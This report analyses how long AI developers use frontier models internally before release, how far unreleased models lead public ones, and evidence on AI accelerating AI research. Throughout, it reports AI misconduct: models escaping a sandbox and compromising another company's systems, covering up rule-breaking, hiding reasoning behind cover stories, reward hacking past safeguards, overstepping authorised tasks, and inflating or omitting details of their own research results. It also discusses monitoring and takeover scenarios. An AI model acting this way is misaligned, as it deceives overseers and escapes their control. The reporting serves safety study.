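OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest example of a developer delaying a model. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. It also promised to expand its testing, slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

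In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The pause came shortly after an incident in July, in which OpenAI models escaped a sandbox during testing and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident.

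This lengthened Astra's internal period, but it is uncertain by how much. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks". The limited release came 27 days after the August 7 determination, but OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those days were extra. Some of the preparation would have been necessary anyway.

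The delay also reduced how much OpenAI could use the model. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because OpenAI had to move them to more secure systems first. It gave priority to safety and alignment work. The new monitoring also used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. The new rules meant OpenAI had Astra for longer, but for part of that time it used the model less and monitored it more closely, so the extra days probably added less risk than the same number would have a few months before.

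Stricter rules can shorten or lengthen the internal period, depending on when they apply. Checks that must happen before staff can use a model delay the start of the period, which shortens it if the release date stays the same. Anthropic's 24-hour check did this on a small scale. OpenAI's new alignment tests for Astra, which a model has to pass before staff can use it, have the same effect. Rules about what a model needs before it can be sold lengthen the period, because staff can keep using the model while the company builds safeguards for customers.

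Government involvement has mostly affected the last step, from limited preview to general release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. That request may account for much of the 13 days between the preview and general release. It did not extend OpenAI's exclusive use of the model, because the partners already had it. In August 2026 the White House was still developing a process for reviewing models before release, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take.

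Anthropic said its own safety measures prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing others, but neither had stopped developing new ones.

### Is the period getting longer or shorter?

The intervals for GPT-4 (at least 195 days) and Mythos Preview (42 days) are not directly comparable. The GPT-4 figure runs from the end of training to general release, while the Mythos Preview figure runs from first staff access to limited release. The models also come from different companies. The apparent fall of about four-fifths in three years could be entirely due to the choice of dates.

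A fairer comparison uses the same company and the same two events. For four OpenAI models, the table has both an announcement date and at least an approximate general release date. The gap between them shows no trend. It was zero for GPT-4, about four months for o3, 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol and a little over a month for GPT-6 Astra, assuming that OpenAI kept to its plan.

Even this comparison is doubtful, because companies announce models for different reasons. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol when partners could already use it, but mentioned Astra only in passing, to explain what had solved some mathematical problems. Without that mention, the gap for Astra would have been much shorter, even though staff would have had the model for just as long.

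The record therefore doesn't establish a trend in either direction. There is good evidence that OpenAI delayed one model in the summer of 2026, that both leading companies added checks before staff access that year, and that competition led both to weaken earlier commitments. The net effect of these changes on a typical model is unknown. To find out, researchers would need the dates of first staff access and general release for several successive models from the same company, including ordinary ones.

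### How much the length matters

For the claim about dangerous capabilities, how many times staff run a model matters more than how many days they have it. A rough calculation shows when a longer period makes a difference. Suppose a company's staff run ten million sessions with a new model in 150 days, or about 67,000 a day. OpenAI's total for internal coding sessions was higher, but this figure could easily be too high for a single unreleased model.

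Using the formula from the previous section, the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once would be:

| Rate of the behaviour | 1 day | 42 days | 195 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Once in 1 million sessions | 6% | 94% | almost 100% |
| Once in 100 million sessions | 0.07% | 3% | 12% |

The length of internal use hardly matters for common behaviour. A single day of heavy use is enough to reveal something that happens once in 10,000 sessions, so even a company that rushed its release would probably see it before customers did. The rarest behaviour would probably not appear even in 195 days of internal use.

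The length of internal use matters most for behaviour that occurs in around one in a million sessions. A developer is likely to see such behaviour before outside users do if staff use the model for six weeks, but not if they use it for only a few days. Mythos Preview's most serious incidents may be this rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early versions covering up their own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. If staff had used the model for a much shorter time, Anthropic might have given it to partners without having seen these cases.

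## How far ahead are unreleased models, and should developers hold them back?

In 2026 the strongest unreleased models were roughly three to six months of progress ahead of any public model. Other new models had no lead. The size of the lead matters because a dangerous capability appears inside a developer first only if no public model already has it. It also affects a growing dispute over whether companies should hold back their best models for longer.

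### Turning time into capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which came out nearly 14 months later, and it scores every other model relative to these two. The gap between two models' scores therefore matters more than either score alone, as Globaia, a website that displays the data, explains.

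Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without this training had improved by only 6 points a year. If progress is steady, a developer's lead is the yearly rate times the delay before release:

lead in points = points per year × days of delay ÷ 365

The 42 days between staff access to Claude Mythos Preview and its limited release therefore correspond to about 1.6 points. A seven-month delay, about as long as GPT-4's, would correspond to about 8 points.

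A lead of 1.6 points is small. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 42 days apart, and their scores differ by 1.8 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. A lead of eight points is much larger, about the gap between GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026.

The result depends heavily on the rate of progress:

| Delay | 6 points a year (before reasoning models) | 14 points a year (trend since September 2024) | 28 points a year (double the trend) |
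|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 105 days | 1.7 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 8.2 | 16.3 |

GPT-4 belongs in the first column because OpenAI released it in 2023. By this measure, its long internal period gave OpenAI a lead of only about 3.5 points. A company that held back a model for seven months today would gain a lead more than twice as large.

The last column shows what would happen if the rate of progress had doubled, and there are signs from late 2026 that it did increase. Epoch reported in its newsletter of November 11, 2026, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 five months earlier, so the best score rose at about 27 points a year between the two. But two models are too few to establish a trend. Epoch's older data, which end on September 1, implied a best score of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval reaching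 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range, so it could be an unusually good model rather than proof of a lasting change.

The calculation also rests on doubtful assumptions. Staff often begin with a snapshot weaker than the version customers later get, which makes the real lead smaller at first. The index measures general ability, but a model can improve much more at hacking than at everything else, as Mythos Preview did. The calculation leaves out the developer's next model. A company may already be testing a stronger model on the day it releases the current one, in which case the public never fully catches up.

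Perhaps the most important problem is that progress comes in jumps with each new model, and a developer gets the whole benefit of a jump as soon as the new model works.

### Comparing scores before and after release

A better estimate compares a new model's score with that of the best model publicly available just before the new model's release. The difference is the developer's lead at the end of the internal period, when its internal version was probably close to the released one.

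| Model | Score | Best public model just before | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 162.5 (Fable 5's score) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | about 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | about 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | about 5 |

Epoch's list has no score for Mythos Preview, so the table uses the score for Fable 5, which was about as strong. The scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 come from the November newsletter, and the others come from the September data. Scores from the two sources may not be perfectly comparable, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points.

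At 14 points a year, a lead of 4 to 6.5 points equals about three and a half to five and a half months of progress. The 33 days between Astra's announcement and its limited release would add only 1.3 points at that rate, but OpenAI had a lead of about 6.5 because the model was so much better than its predecessors.

An unreleased model is not always ahead of released ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on this index, although both came out before it. If it had done something dangerous while it was only in internal use, that would have been weak evidence for the claim, unless the dangerous act required a skill that the general index doesn't measure.

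An unreleased model can also be much further ahead of its developer's own products than of other companies' products. Anthropic's best model on sale in early April, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155.0, about 7.5 points below Mythos Preview. But on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. Publicly available models had nearly caught up in general ability, though not necessarily in hacking, within two months of Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview.

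### Mathematical results as evidence of the lead

Mathematical results provide a separate way to estimate how far ahead unreleased models are. A solution to a famous open problem can be dated and verified by experts or software, and companies like to announce one even when they aren't ready to sell the model that found it. OpenAI made a similar early announcement in July 2025, when an experimental model reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

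The results of 2026 were far harder to achieve. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, the long-running one that later found ways around restrictions, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this was the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem.

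The nearest public match was probably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI gave a limited release in September, 106 days after the Erdős announcement. At release, OpenAI credited Astra with solving or making substantial progress on decades-old open problems in fields from geometry to cryptography, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported. If Astra was as good at such problems as the earlier model, outsiders waited at most three and a half months for the same ability. They may have waited less, since an older public model might have solved the Erdős problem if run for long enough.

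By then the internal models had advanced further. The September article also mentioned an unreleased research version of Claude that had made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. In the same month as Astra's release, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize.

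The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was proved two months later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20 that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified that the proof is correct. The work took from October 6 to November 16, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026).

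This is strong evidence of what Anthropic had inside the company that autumn, but weaker evidence of a gap between its internal and public models. Alpöge is an expert who guided Claude through weeks of work, which few customers could have done. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 a week before he finished, and nobody can tell from the proof how far a customer would have got with that model.

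OpenAI's October results depended less on expert help, so they look more like an ability of the model itself. The company released hundreds at once, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) noted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a newsletter issue summarising the coverage. Torres gives the total as 377, while Kai Williams counts 706 significant results.

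Another October result suggests that the leading developers were close to each other. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, on October 16 with no human input. The algorithm is faster than most experts had thought possible. OpenAI published an equivalent result from its own AI ten days later.

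It is hard to tell when a public model catches up on any of these problems. Once a proof is published, a later model may have been trained on it, so repeating the proof doesn't show that the model could have found it. A fair test needs a different unsolved problem of about the same difficulty, and there is no good way to measure how hard an unsolved problem is. A company can also use far more computing power on one problem than a customer would. The Erdős case gives the only figure here, a rough three and a half months, which is consistent with the lead in benchmark scores.

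People disagree about whether a lead in mathematics means a lead in anything dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Kai Williams thought that AI might be close to superintelligence, but that this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Hacking is probably closer to mathematics than most dangerous abilities, because a model can try an attack on a computer and see at once whether it worked. Designing a pathogen requires laboratory experiments, so skill at proofs is a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

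### Models that developers held back

Companies have delayed or restricted models for different reasons. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public mainly because people might misuse it, while OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior.

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The model can find unknown flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers, so the company gave it to defenders first. This decision was voluntary, as Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The company judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if the model went on general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

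Project Glasswing also gave Anthropic time. The company planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to develop its next models for general release and their safeguards. Fable 5 followed in June with filters for hacking requests, which fits that plan.

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

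Cancelling the release of a model that oversteps its permissions protects customers, but it doesn't make the model any safer for staff to use. Such a model could do more damage with its access inside the company than it could in a customer's office. By contrast, keeping Mythos Preview away from criminals removed much of the danger that worried Anthropic.

The most detailed account so far of disagreement among staff is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on November 24. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others questioned whether to train new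 ones at all.

The sources gave two main technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story". Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

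OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The report is hard to weigh because all of its sources were anonymous. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but few compared with the thousands of people who work at these companies, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. "Far more powerful" is also imprecise. Both companies had released new models earlier that month, so their unreleased models can only have been far ahead if each already had the next generation running. The mathematical results make that plausible. The shelving of GPT-6.1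 Astra independently supports what the report says about safety, at least for one model.

### The case for holding models back

The best reason to hold back a model is to prevent misuse by outsiders. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws and the developer time to build better filters.

Holding a model back works only while no comparable model is on sale elsewhere. If a rival releases one a few weeks later, attackers can use that instead, so the delay gives defenders only those few weeks. That time may still be useful, because a patch for a widely used browser protects everyone who installs it, however strong the next model is.

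Some people would go further and have developers never release their most powerful models. As Mills reported, companies could instead sell products in fields such as science and enterprise software while keeping the underlying models private. This would protect the public from direct misuse, but it would leave a few companies as the only users of the strongest AI.

### The case against longer delays

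The fullest argument against delay is *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario. The essay recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author presents these views as personal and tentative.

The argument is mainly about an AI that could take over from humans, either for its own goals or on behalf of a small group. If a company uses one model internally to build a more capable successor, the first model's goals will shape the successor's. If the first model is misaligned and does most of the research, the successor is likely to be misaligned too, and a safety test before public release would come too late for the company to intervene.

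One view is that a company is unlikely to be able to withhold a dangerous successor model for long, because a sufficiently capable model could fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding what to do with it. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful, and the model might escape or be stolen.

Delaying release also has drawbacks, according to the essay. It widens the gap between what the companies know and what everyone else knows, so society has less time to react. It concentrates power in the company that has the model and denies outside researchers a tool for studying AI safety. In the author's view, a limited release such as Project Glasswing avoids few of these drawbacks, because broad public use does more to reveal what a model can do and to make people aware of it.

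Forecasts about mathematics show how large that gap in knowledge can be. Kai Williams reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that Alpöge found his proof on a Sunday night and announced it that Friday, after asking Anthropic's chief executive whether he could. The delay was short, but the public learned what the model could do only when someone at the company chose to announce it.

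The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over the next one to five years is unclear, because gradual release also teaches defenders what to expect. The answer may also differ between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but refusing dangerous biology requests hinders fewer defenders than refusing hacking requests. The essay also accepts that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models well behind internal ones permanently, so that defenders always have the better tools. This would be expensive and require great discipline, however, and if a company then released a much stronger model all at once, society would be less prepared than if it had seen each step.

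The author considers faster AI research the most serious drawback of early release. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. Developers can try to block such uses. Although early release makes the race more visible, it could also make it more dangerous.

Delaying a release can reduce the risk inside the company if internal work slows too. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, it also paused some training and put many internal workloads on hold. The criticism that delay leaves the internal danger untouched applies much better to a company that keeps a model off the market while its own staff use it as much as before. The essay accepts that a delayed release could be a first step towards slowing internal use, and asks people who support delay for that reason to say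 so.

Laws can unintentionally widen the gap between unreleased and public models. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. One concern is that such rules, and proposals to make companies liable for substantial harm, could delay public release while having less effect on internal use. A rule that applied before staff could use a model would avoid this problem, though outsiders would find it harder to enforce.

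OpenAI argues for a middle course, widening access in stages and monitoring for problems at each one. It handled Astra this way, starting with restricted staff access, then allowing wider staff use, and then extending access to partners and paying users. Faults can then appear while few people have the model. But each stage helps only if monitoring catches the problems, and a model that hides its reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this policy because it ends with the company selling access to the model.

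The case for holding back a model is strongest when outsiders could do serious harm with it, defenders can use the extra time, and no rival sells anything similar. Mythos Preview met the first two conditions, and for a while rivals may have sold nothing with similar hacking skills. The case is much weaker for a model that deceives its developer. If such a model is too dangerous for customers, the company needs a good explanation of why its own engineers can use it safely.

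Longer delays also make the claim about dangerous capabilities more likely to be true. They give the developer more time alone with a model that is ahead of all public ones, and they keep it from outsiders, who would otherwise be the most likely to misuse it first. The essay proposes that companies release models that are nearly or fully able to automate AI research to the public before using them for that research. Customers would then get the first chance to use a dangerous capability, but in settings where the model could not yet influence its successor.

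## What do developers use unreleased models for?

Developers use their unreleased models mainly to write software and do AI research. They also use them to produce training data, grade other models, look for security flaws and do office work. Companies describe these uses more often than they measure them, and they seldom separate work done with unreleased models from work done with released ones.

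The early uses were modest. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said its staff had been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate AI output. In most of these jobs, a person could ask the model for something and check its answer.

In May 2025, Google announced AlphaEvolve, an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, and software tests each version and keeps the best ones to build on. By then, Google had spent more than a year using one of the results, a better way to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. This recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. The system ran on ordinary Gemini models, so Google's advantage came from the unreleased software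 around them. The 1% saving is small, but it is an early case of a company's AI speeding up the training of its successors.

Models have since become able to do much longer tasks. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a measure by METR, the evaluation organisation, of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The figure rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A four-minute task might be drafting a reply to a customer, while a 12-hour task might take a programmer more than a full working day.

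### What staff use the models for

Programming is the best-documented use. Kwon and Casper noted in January 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Clark added that people increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. At OpenAI, coding agents became part of researchers' daily work during 2026, according to a company post that the programmer Willison (2026) discussed on his blog. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring.

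These figures are hard to interpret. An engineer may have spent an hour instructing and correcting the AI to get one line of code, so writing 90% of the code doesn't mean doing 90% of the work. Much of the code also came from models that customers could already buy.

Researchers run more experiments when AI makes code quicker to write. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Staff also described early signs of models working more autonomously in some parts of training.

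Developers also use models to help train and evaluate other models. Claude Mythos Preview's training, for example, used generated data and automated reviews. When one model grades another's answers, the grades can determine which behaviour the training rewards. If the grader has a blind spot, the new model may learn to exploit it.

Security work uses the same skills that make a model dangerous. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for unknown software flaws, and selected partners could do the same within weeks.

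There is less evidence about office work. Kwon and Casper list several things a company might do with its strongest models, including moderating content, planning business strategy and analysing users' private behaviour. Their most concrete example is Elon Musk's statement that Grok, his company's model, would read every post and watch more than 100 million videos a day to decide what to show people. Grok is also a public product, so this example involves using AI on data that customers can't reach, but not necessarily using an unreleased model.

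### How staff use differs from customer use

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external use by how the company configures the model, what access it gives, and how much is at stake. Internal models often have fewer safeguards and more permissions. Customers use a model through an interface that limits, meters and logs their use, while some employees can change the model's instructions or connect it to other systems. Internal work may also have larger consequences because it affects what the company builds next.

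Suppose an online shop and an AI developer each ask an agent to speed up a program. The shop wants to calculate its product recommendations faster, and the developer wants to train its next model faster. This hypothetical comparison uses the permissions that Kwon and Casper describe:

| | The shop's agent | The developer's staff agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | The shop's own software | Private experimental code for AI models |
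| Jobs it can start | Calculations on the shop's machines | Training runs |
| Other AI it can call | Services the shop pays for | Other internal models, perhaps without refusal training |
| Who can loosen its safeguards | The AI developer, within the terms it offers | Some of the staff who use it |
| Who suffers from a hidden error | The shop and its customers | Potentially everyone who uses the next model |

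Either agent could cause serious damage. An error by the shop's agent normally affects only the shop, but an error in the training code can end up in a product that many other organisations use.

Internal systems also change more often. Customers want a model to behave consistently, so developers sell distinct versions, which gives testers a fixed version to test. But a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. Kwon and Casper point out that once one AI system can call others, edit the code they depend on and start training runs, no single check covers the combined risk. A reviewer who checks only the first system's output would miss what the others did with it.

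The comparison describes what companies can do, and a careful company may allow much less. It still explains why a released model's behavior with customers is a poor predictor of its behavior with staff.

### How a model helps to build its successor

AI research is the use most relevant to the argument about dangerous capabilities, because it affects how quickly the next model arrives and what it can do. Staff use the current model to write code and run experiments, then build the best methods into its successor. They use the successor for the next round of research before the public gets access to it.

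Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to do more of the work of developing new ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", according to Kwon and Casper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human help. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

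Speeding up one part of research does not speed up the whole by the same amount. Let f be the share of the original work that AI speeds up, and let k be how many times faster that part becomes. If the steps happen one after another, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 - f) + f/k)

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it 12 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half would take as long as before. Readers raised this limit in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to use the amount of code Anthropic produced to estimate how much faster its researchers worked. A company could report a much larger increase in code, but only if its staff were writing code they wouldn't previously have thought worth the effort. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

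Staff's own estimates are much higher than most estimates of overall progress. LessWrong user wunan shared a comment on an Anthropic system card in which heavy AI users at the company estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of more than three. By October 2026, staff polls on Slack gave an average of about 12 times for the most capable internal model, according to Brinsa. The polls were informal, and people voted with emoji.

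There are good reasons to doubt such numbers. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but people may still misjudge how the tools affect their speed. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

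In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people with AI tools take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't a priority before. An engineer might build a chart in five minutes that would once have taken an hour, a 12-fold speed-up, but the company gains almost nothing if nobody needed the chart.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview combined a staff survey with examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers. Anthropic found that the model had improved by more than the previous trend predicted, but attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up research. In April, it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

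### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

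The assessors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. They also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let them place a model Anthropic never released on the same timeline as models it had sold.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times instead.

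The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

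The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. Most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

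Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding the newer internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Outsiders who judge the pace of progress by public releases may therefore be late to notice a change in it.

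How much of the acceleration comes from AI is less certain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause, but the staff had no consensus.

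These estimates are compatible with the Slack polls. If overall progress doubled and AI provided 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made research about 1.8 times faster. By the formula above, a 12-fold speed-up on roughly half of the work would produce this result. The other half might include waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. This is only a consistency check, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how the work divides, and the 12-fold figure is very uncertain.

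Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to protect details that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to point out where redactions mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

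The redactions weaken the finding, but it still has value because METR was free to publish conclusions that Anthropic disliked, and its criticism of the company's August risk report was one. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### Anthropic's own threshold

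According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI in the public version of its August report, but put it below a factor of two. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

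METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies to acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Anthropic relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen current models do.

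On this basis, Anthropic can accept the threshold without conceding that its current models had already doubled the speed of research. The difference is partly that METR's doubling includes hiring and other factors, while the part due to AI is about 1.8 times. The estimates are too uncertain for the gap between 1.8 and 2 to mean much, so it made sense for Anthropic to act before the measurement was settled.

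In its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, Google lists its two thresholds for AI research, one for automation and one for acceleration, as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Each company writes its own thresholds, so this doesn't establish that Google is behind Anthropic.

### Epoch AI's test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether models can make research discoveries by themselves. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper describing it to invent a method that would improve on an existing strong method by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization did.

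Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip, about the same as running 125 such chips for a day. They had no internet access and had to do the whole project, from finding an idea to analysing the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers adjusted for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

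Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their reasoning shows that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything the models produced, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

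Newer models whose training data probably included the method also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and making them work.

An earlier study suggests a different weak point, open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most tests use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. The study instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the answers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

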